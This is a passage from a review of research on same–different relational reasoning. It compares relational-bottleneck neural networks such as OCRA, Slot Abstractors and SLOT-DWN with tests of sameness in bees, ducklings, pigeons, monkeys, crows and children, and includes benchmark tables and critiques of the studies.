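| GAMR | 83.5 | 72.2 | 66.2 |
| Slots and relation network | 77.3 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| Slots and transformer | 68.5 | 74.0 | 78.3 |
| OCRA | 88.0 | 85.3 | 92.8 |
| SLOT-DWN | 98.6 | 88.5 | 91.5 |

The comparison between OCRA and the slot transformer is the most informative. Both have pretrained slots, a transformer and about 2.07 million parameters, but only the slot transformer receives the objects' features. OCRA scores 11 to 20 points higher. This is good evidence that withholding features helps when there are few training objects, although the 95 test characters are the same general kind as the five used in training.

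### Mixing relational and ordinary attention

OCRA's computation grows quickly with the number of objects in an image. A hundred objects form 4,950 pairs, and a transformer that compares every pair with every other makes about 24.5 million comparisons in each layer. *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) replaces this stage with the Abstractor's relational cross-attention, which needs only 10,000 comparisons for the same objects. Its multiple heads can also represent several relations at once, which OCRA could not do.

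The Slot Abstractor alternates relational cross-attention with ordinary self-attention. The bottleneck holds because the self-attention operates on vectors that start out as positions and never receive the objects' features. Self-attention can therefore relate one relation to another, as RMTS requires. Mondal and colleagues found that the model needed both this alternation and the separation of features from positions to perform well. The model handled problems with more than 100 objects and several rules. Slot attention works less well on photographs, so for those they applied it to the features of a pretrained DINO transformer.

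*Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) describes a network that represents relations between relations without attention. The network computes relations between objects as inner products, compares groups of these relations with learned templates, and repeats both steps on the results. In the paper's experiments, standard transformers had difficulty learning relational tasks from limited data, and the network also outperformed CoRelNet, which considers only pairs of objects.

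SLOT-DWN also stops using attention once it has found the objects. It converts each slot into a string of bits and compares two objects one bit at a time. A four-entry look-up table takes the two bits at the same position in both strings and returns one bit. A table for equality returns 1 for 00 and 11, and 0 for 01 and 10. For the same–different task, the whole network has about half as many parameters as OCRA.

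Eren and colleagues say that the shared tables make the learned rules independent of features by construction, which seems too strong. There are 16 possible tables with two inputs, and only two of them depend only on whether the bits match. Four others copy or invert one object's bit and ignore the other. Using the same tables for every pair of objects does not stop training from choosing one of these four, so the learned rules can still depend on features. Counting how many trained tables do this would show how well the bottleneck keeps features out.

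### Thirteen unfamiliar kinds of shape

Held-out characters are a mild test compared with the shape sets of Puebla and Bowers (2024), who trained seven networks on closed curves and tested them on 13 other kinds of shape, such as filled polygons, arrows and straight lines. The easiest of the four tasks was match-to-sample, in which the network picks which of two shapes matches a third. The others were same–different, hierarchical equality with pictures, and the choice form of RMTS. The number of training images rose from 28,000 for the first two tasks to 196,000 for RMTS.

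Besides OCRA, GAMR, ResNet-50 and CLIP, the networks included a model combining slots with a relation network, a vision transformer that reprocesses its own output, and a "glimpse" network that processes the image through a moving window. The table gives average accuracy on the 13 unfamiliar kinds, where guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Match-to-sample | Same–different | Hierarchical equality | RMTS |
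|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| CLIP transformer | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| OCRA | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| Slots and relation network | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Recurrent transformer | 81.7 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Glimpse network | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |

All six alternatives beat ResNet-50 on match-to-sample, for which a general sense of similarity is enough. Their advantage shrinks as the tasks become more relational. On the two tasks that require comparing relations, OCRA does no better than ResNet-50, even though OCRA was designed for such problems. Neither the slot network with a relation network nor the recurrent transformer learns these two tasks, even on the training curves. CLIP's performance varies little between tasks, but in the same–different task it does not reach high accuracy on seven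 of the 13 kinds.

Puebla and Bowers also measured which pixels influenced the answers. OCRA and most of the other specialized networks relied mainly on the objects and ignored the background, even for unfamiliar shapes. The networks could therefore find the objects, but Puebla and Bowers conclude that current designs cannot abstract relations from object representations like these.

That conclusion fits the two hardest tasks better than it fits same–different. A network can find an object and still represent it badly. OCRA's slots had learned only from SVRT images, so they may give similar vectors to two rectangles that differ slightly, or different vectors to two copies of an unfamiliar shape. A single inner product could not then separate "same" from "different". The ESBN's perfect scores on centred shapes also fit this explanation, because two copies of a centred shape had identical vectors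 and the comparison worked for all 13 kinds. Measuring OCRA's inner products for matching and mismatched pairs of each kind would help locate the problem.

Training on more varied shapes did not solve the problem of generalizing to new ones. Puebla and Bowers trained ResNet-50, GAMR and CLIP on nine kinds of shape and tested them on four more, including rectangles and connected circles. GAMR did best, but its accuracy fell markedly on the new kinds, especially in tasks involving relations between pairs.

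*The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* found a similar pattern in an earlier same–different test. Slots, GAMR and the glimpse network tended to outperform ResNet-50 on the sets that were hardest for it, but no network did well on all of them. The ESBN stayed at chance even on the curves it was trained on.

### What the bottleneck throws away

A strict bottleneck also removes information that other tasks need. The ESBN can solve identity rules without information about what any object looks like because the input includes the four candidates, and the network only has to select the right one. It could not output the missing object's colour, because the inner products don't encode colour.

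A single inner product also mixes properties. Suppose an object's vector has one part for colour and one for shape, each of length 1, and different colours or shapes are at right angles. A red square then has an inner product of 1 with both a red circle and a blue square, so later layers cannot use this value to distinguish a colour match from a shape match. Two heads, one for each property, separate the two cases by giving (1, 0) for the red circle and (0, 1) for the blue square.

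The properties have to be separated first. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the bottleneck itself can lead a network to separate the properties that matter to its task from one another.

The designers accept that a complete separation may be too strict. In their review, Webb and colleagues note that human reasoning mixes concrete and abstract influences, and they suggest a graded bottleneck that lets through a controlled amount of object information. They had earlier proposed encouraging the ESBN's separation with a penalty during training instead of enforcing it. With a graded bottleneck, researchers could also increase the amount of object information step by step and see when the network starts to memorize its training objects.

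### Ordinary networks without the constraint

These designs do not show that a network needs a bottleneck to learn equality. The small networks in Geiger et al. and in Tong and Pehlevan received complete object vectors and still generalized to new objects. Meta-learning and auxiliary losses have also helped ordinary image networks without removing any features.

The number of training objects may explain much of the disagreement about whether ordinary networks with memories can generalize to new objects. Webb and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues in which such networks generalized after training on a dense sample of random 50-number vectors. One of these networks did poorly when Webb and colleagues trained it on only five characters. The bottleneck seems to greatly reduce the amount of training data a network needs.

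A standard transformer already has the components needed to form a relational bottleneck. Its attention heads compute inner products, and its vectors encode both position and features. If training produces a value matrix that passes on position and ignores features, the head effectively performs relational cross-attention. But training may not produce such a matrix, and the Abstractor's success is not evidence that standard transformers learn one.

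A researcher could settle this for a particular network by taking a head that compares two objects and replacing the features in its values with those of other objects, while leaving the attention weights alone. If the answers stayed the same, the head would be using the objects only to compute their similarity. The CLIP transformer has a single "different" direction that works across 256 coloured shapes. One would expect such a head to produce a direction like this, but a network that passes features along and compares them later could also produce it.

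## Animal and infant tests of sameness, and how networks compare

Psychologists test whether animals recognize sameness much as machine-learning researchers test networks, by training on some objects and testing on others. They have also argued for decades about which simpler cues an animal could be using instead, and many of these arguments apply to networks too.

### Honeybees in a maze

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and his colleagues tested honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. Each bee passed a sample, such as a blue disc, at the entrance and then chose between two arms, one marked with the same colour and the other with a different colour. Some bees found sugar water in the matching arm, and others found it in the non-matching arm.

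*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reports that after 60 trials with only two colours, bees could match new black-and-white gratings. Bees trained on gratings could match new colours, and the ability also transferred between odours and colours. According to *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018), the bees were correct about 75 percent of the time in both the original and transfer tests, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

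Many image networks cannot handle a change as large as the one from colours to gratings. The CLIP transformer that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on coloured shapes performed at chance on squiggles. But the bees' test was easier in one respect, because vertical and horizontal gratings look so different that even a rough comparison would tell them apart.

Critics suggested that bees match because foragers tend to stay with one kind of flower. Giurfa replies that this habit depends on getting food from the flower, whereas the sample in the maze gave none. He adds that the habit would not explain why other bees learned to choose the non-matching stimulus. He concedes that nobody can control what a free-flying forager has learned outdoors. In some of these tasks the bees' first choices were random, which he takes as a sign that they had no prior bias. Cope and colleagues, however, see signs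 in the 2001 data that bees preferred the non-matching stimulus early on.

### A bee-brain model that detects novelty

Cope and colleagues built a network that reproduces the bees' results without comparing the two stimuli directly. It is based on the mushroom bodies, parts of the insect brain that link sights and smells to rewards. Its 144 input neurons activate 5,000 Kenyon cells through fixed random connections. The Kenyon cells drive eight output neurons, divided into a "go" group and a "no-go" group.

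The model depends on a property of real Kenyon cells, whose response can fall by up to half when a stimulus is repeated. Cope and colleagues multiply the response to the stimulus seen at the entrance by 0.7 when the bee meets it again. Six inhibitory neurons add up the activity of all the Kenyon cells, and their threshold is so high that only a new stimulus activates them.

A reduced version of the model shows how this produces a choice. Let I be the activity of the inhibitory neurons, u the strength of their connection to "go", and v the strength of their connection to "no-go". If the stimulus itself excites both outputs equally, then

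go − no-go = (v − u)I.

For a repeated stimulus, I is 0 and the network has no preference. For a new stimulus, it tends to choose "go" if u is smaller than v and "no-go" if u is larger. In training, u rises by 0.02 each time the bee chooses a new stimulus and gets no reward, and falls by 0.01 each time it is rewarded for choosing one. Because the bee learns only when it chooses a new stimulus, a bee rewarded for matching learns only from its mistakes, while one rewarded for non-matching learns only from its correct choices.

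The model can apply what it learns to new stimuli because u is the same for every stimulus. Each stimulus has its own group of eight input neurons, so the neurons for the transfer stimuli are silent throughout training. Marcus's argument about silent units does not apply, because the connection that has to change comes after the signals from all stimuli are summed. When Cope and colleagues blocked learning in the inhibitory pathway, the model no longer transferred to new stimuli.

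The inhibitory neurons meet part of the definition of an abstract representation, because their activity determines the choice and doesn't depend on what the stimuli are. But this activity only signals that a stimulus has not appeared recently. If two identical discs appeared side by side for the first time, both would count as new, just as two different discs would. The model can therefore pass a test of sameness without representing a relation between two objects. Cope and colleagues call this a rather limited form of concept learning.

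Real bees may not work this way. The response of Kenyon cells stays weaker for several minutes, but Giurfa reports that bees remember the sample for only about five seconds. The model also reduces the response only to the stimulus at the entrance, although a bee that looked back and forth between the arms would see both stimuli repeatedly. Bees can also match arrays of two or three items by number when the items look different, so that no stimulus is repeated.

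### Ducklings and infants

Ducklings seem to learn about sameness without any reward. Soon after hatching, they learn to recognize and follow a moving object, normally their mother, in a process called imprinting. Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, showed newly hatched mallards a moving pair of objects that were either the same or different in shape or colour. For example, a duckling that had seen two spheres might then choose between a pair of pyramids and a pair consisting of a cube and a cuboid (University of Oxford, *Bird-brained?*, 2016).

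According to Live Science's *These Ducks Aren't Lame*, 32 of 47 ducklings (68 percent) followed the pair with the familiar relation in the shape experiment, and 45 of 66 (also 68 percent) did so in the colour experiment. If every duckling had chosen at random, 32 or more of the 47 in the shape experiment would follow that pair about 1 percent of the time.

That calculation treats each duckling as having made one clear choice, but the researchers counted how often it approached each pair. In a comment quoted by Gizmodo, Jan Langbein and Birger Puppe objected that many ducklings' approaches were "simply random". Cosmos' *Double doubts on duckling data* reports that their reanalysis supported the effect for shape but not for colour. Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, also questioned the conclusions on statistical grounds, though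 he said elsewhere that the study would have looked like a promising pilot. In *Response to Comments on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, Martinho and Kacelnik defended their analysis as the most appropriate for the data.

Even if the effect is real, the ducklings may have learned something other than sameness, because a pair of different objects is also more varied and less symmetrical than a pair of identical ones. Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019), in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*, tested variety on its own, using cubes with nine coloured squares on each face. Of 12 ducklings that had seen multicoloured cubes, ten preferred a new multicoloured cube to a plain one in the first test, but the preference faded over the next four tests. Ducklings that had seen plain cubes did not differ detectably from ducklings that had seen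 none. Variety alone can therefore influence what a duckling follows, at least when the duckling has already seen varied objects.

Human infants also learn the relation without rewards. According to International Business Times, University of Iowa psychologist Edward Wasserman said that seven-month-olds can distinguish same from different after seeing at least four pairs. In the ABA study, infants of the same age also learned from exposure alone. The closest network experiment is by Geiger and colleagues, whose LSTM learned ABA from positive examples but saw all 380 training sequences many times.

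### How many pictures pigeons and monkeys need

Anthony Wright, Jeffrey Katz and their colleagues measured how transfer to new pictures depends on the number of training pictures. An animal saw two pictures and reported whether they were the same. The researchers started with eight pictures and repeatedly doubled the set, up to 1,024. At each stage they mixed in pairs of new pictures and scored the animal's first response to them.

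Pigeons, rhesus monkeys and capuchin monkeys trained with eight pictures learned the training pairs but did not transfer to new pictures. Monkeys needed 128 training pictures, and pigeons 256, before they did as well on new pictures as on the training pictures, with both scores above 80 percent. *Same/different concept learning by primates and birds* reports that Clark's nutcrackers and black-billed magpies learned as readily as the monkeys. In *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016), the nutcrackers showed partial transfer with eight pictures.

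How well pigeons transfer to new pictures depends on the size of their first training set. *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons* reports that pigeons that started with 64 pictures did as well on new pictures as on the training ones, and that pigeons that started with 32 or 64 transferred as well as monkeys did at those set sizes. Starting with eight pictures seems to teach pigeons a habit that interferes with later transfer, so part of the difference between the species may come from the training procedure.

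These groups also provide evidence that the pigeons did not memorize pairs. Pigeons learned the task as fast with 32 pictures, which form 1,024 ordered pairs, as with 8, which form 64. They learned only somewhat more slowly with 1,024 pictures, which form more than a million pairs.

A smaller set of sounds gave a similar result. Wright, Shyan and Jitsumori (1990), in *Auditory same/different concept learning by monkeys*, trained two rhesus monkeys on 38 sounds. The monkeys were 78.8 percent correct on new sounds and 77.3 percent on the familiar ones.

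Some networks need far fewer training objects. Tong and Pehlevan estimate that a rich network reaches 97.5 percent accuracy with five symbols, while lazy networks can need hundreds or thousands. Tartaglini and colleagues' ImageNet transformer needed about 1,024 squiggles to transfer well to other kinds of objects. These numbers overlap with those for animals but don't measure the same thing. Tong and Pehlevan's symbols are random vectors given to the network in clean form, whereas a pigeon has to recognize each picture by sight. A network may also train on the same few pairs thousands of times.

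Transfer scores can overstate or understate what an animal or network has learned about sameness. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to match red and green, then did fairly well with yellow and blue. Pigeons tend to treat yellow like red and blue like green, so the new colours were hardly new to them. The CLIP transformer's transfer between coloured shapes and photographs may have a similar explanation. By contrast, *Macphail (1987) Revisited* notes that pigeons tend to fear new things, which can disrupt their matching even if they have learned the relation. Similarly, the character-trained CLIP transformer could distinguish most pairs of new objects but failed the test because its threshold was in the wrong place.

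### Display entropy

Many experiments with pigeons use arrays of 16 small icons instead of pairs, and an animal can sort such arrays by how varied they are. Wasserman, Michael Young and their colleagues measure this variety as entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of icons of type i. In an array of 16 identical icons, the only share is 1, so H is 0. In an array of 16 different icons, each share is 1/16 and contributes 1/16 × 4, which adds up to 4 bits.

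Suppose a pigeon trained on these two kinds of array answers "different" whenever an array's entropy is above 2 bits. The table shows how it would answer for other arrays.

| Array | Entropy in bits | Are all icons the same? | Pigeon's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 | yes | same |
| 15 identical icons and 1 other | 0.34 | no | same |
| 8 icons of one type and 8 of another | 1 | no | same |
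| 2 different icons | 1 | no | same |
| 8 different icons | 3 | no | different |
| 16 different icons | 4 | no | different |

Real pigeons follow this pattern, though less sharply. In experiments that Young and Wasserman published in 1997, the proportion of "different" responses to mixed arrays rose gradually with entropy. As the number of icons fell in related experiments, pigeons still recognized arrays of identical icons but answered "same" more often to arrays of different ones. Most people treat any array with an odd icon as different, although a minority respond more like pigeons.

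Array size also affected some vision–language models, which chose the matching relation more often when each image contained more objects. But those objects followed patterns such as ABA, so the result does not show that the models used entropy. The mixed arrays in the table would be a better test, because a network that judged every array with an odd icon to be "different" could not be using a simple entropy threshold of this kind.

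### Matching one relation to another

David Premack reported in 1983 that chimpanzees succeeded at relational match-to-sample only after training with a language-like system of symbols. In 1997 Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported success in chimpanzees without language training, but those chimpanzees had learned to choose one token for identical pairs and another for different pairs. That training gave them a symbol for each relation, so the result narrows Premack's claim without refuting it.

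Geiger and colleagues prepared a network in a similar way to the chimpanzees, training it on basic equality and then reusing it for hierarchical equality. But the network's architecture fixed the order of the steps, whereas the chimpanzees had to organize the steps themselves.

Baboons learned to match arrays of 16 icons in 2001, but did worse with fewer icons. Robert Cook and Wasserman showed in 2007 that pigeons could also learn relational matching with arrays. Entropy can explain such results. Some baboons later learned to match pairs, but only after thousands of trials.

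Anna Smirnova and her colleagues reported in 2015 that two hooded crows matched pairs by relation without training on that task, after learning to match single items by colour, shape and number. Two crows are a small sample, and their earlier training may have taught them much of what they needed. But their success is harder to explain by differences in variety, because same and different pairs differ much less in variety than same and different 16-icon arrays do.

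Young children find the version with pairs difficult. Stella Christie and Dedre Gentner (2014) found that children under four failed it, even with some initial feedback, but that certain kinds of experience with words helped them. Jean-Rémy Hochmann and colleagues (2017) found that three-year-olds could match 16-item arrays but not pairs, and that most children did not reliably match pairs until about six. From age four, some children grouped mixed arrays with the all-different ones, and these children tended to explain their choices with the words "same" and "different".

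Without pretraining, Lepori and colleagues' vision transformer also did much worse at relational matching than at comparing two objects, and it learned the matching task only with auxiliary losses. These losses are only loosely comparable to words or tokens, because they gave the learner extra information but no label for "same".

### The case against abstract sameness in animals

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that animals do not represent sameness as an abstract relation. They accept that animals perceive how similar things are, but say that most same–different tasks require only an estimate of how much the items in a display vary. An animal can answer "same" when this estimate is low, and solve relational matching by choosing the display whose variability is closest to the sample's. In their view, only humans treat a relation as something separate from its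 perceptual basis, with roles that any objects can fill.

Experiments with two items answer part of this argument by showing that animals do not need large arrays, and *Same/different concept learning by primates and birds* presents them as contradicting the view that animals cannot learn the concept. But the entropy of two items is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so entropy alone determines the correct answer. Accuracy on such pairs therefore cannot show whether the animal judged sameness or variability.

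Giurfa defends a more practical standard. He argues that bees meet the criteria researchers apply to vertebrates, so "concept" appropriately describes what they do, whatever form their knowledge takes. Cope and colleagues' model shows a weakness of this standard, because a novelty detector would also meet it.

Penn and colleagues' objection also applies to networks. The four-unit solution outputs "different" when a weighted measure of the difference between two objects is large enough, which is close to the strategy they describe. Lepori and colleagues added a "different" direction to one pair and showed that a later comparison used it. But every pair in that experiment either matched or did not, so the direction could represent high variability just as well as "different". Testing it on larger mixed arrays might show which it represents.

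### Are pigeons like lazy networks?

In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan suggest that pigeons may resemble lazy networks, because they need a lot of training and remain sensitive to irrelevant details. Humans, and perhaps language-trained apes, may resemble rich networks. Their suggestion builds on a proposal by Wasserman and colleagues that animals fall along a continuum from perceptual to conceptual behaviour. Tong and Pehlevan present the idea as speculation and acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure richness in a living brain.

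Pigeons' sensitivity to entropy fits the suggestion but only weakly supports it, because a rich network trained only on 16-icon arrays might also learn to use entropy, which was a perfect cue in that training.

The carryover effect fits lazy learning less well. In theory, a fully lazy network trained for long enough on 32 pictures reaches the same solution whether it started with all 32 or with eight of them. For pigeons, the starting set made a lasting difference, which would be less surprising in a learner whose features change. However, pigeons stop training on a set once they are accurate enough, well short of the training the theory assumes, so the effect doesn't rule out lazy learning.

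Recordings from pigeons' brains during training would be more informative. If pigeons are lazy learners, the neurons that respond to the pictures should change little, and most of the change should occur where the brain turns those neurons' signals into a choice.

The table pairs each kind of test with the nearest network experiments.

| Test | Animals and infants | Networks | Conditions that differ |
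|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer after training on two stimuli | Bees: about 75% on new stimuli after 60 trials | ESBN: at least 95% on 98 new characters after training on two | Bees had foraged outdoors; the ESBN has a built-in comparison |
| Exposure without reward | Ducklings: about 68% after one pair, disputed; infants: at least four pairs | LSTM: learns ABA from 380 positive sequences | Innate preferences; the LSTM repeats its sequences many times |
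| More training objects | Full transfer with 128 pictures for monkeys and 64 to 256 for pigeons | Rich networks: 3 to 5 symbols; ImageNet transformer: about 1,024 squiggles | Random vectors or images; pretraining; order of training |
| Variety in arrays | Pigeons: "different" responses rise with entropy and fall in small arrays | Vision–language models: more relation matches with more objects | Patterns such as ABA instead of all-same and all-different arrays; no task training for the models |
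| Relational matching with pairs | Two crows succeed; children under four usually fail | CLIP transformer: 98.3%; same design without pretraining: 50.1% | Crows had learned identity matching; the networks trained on 6,400 labelled images |
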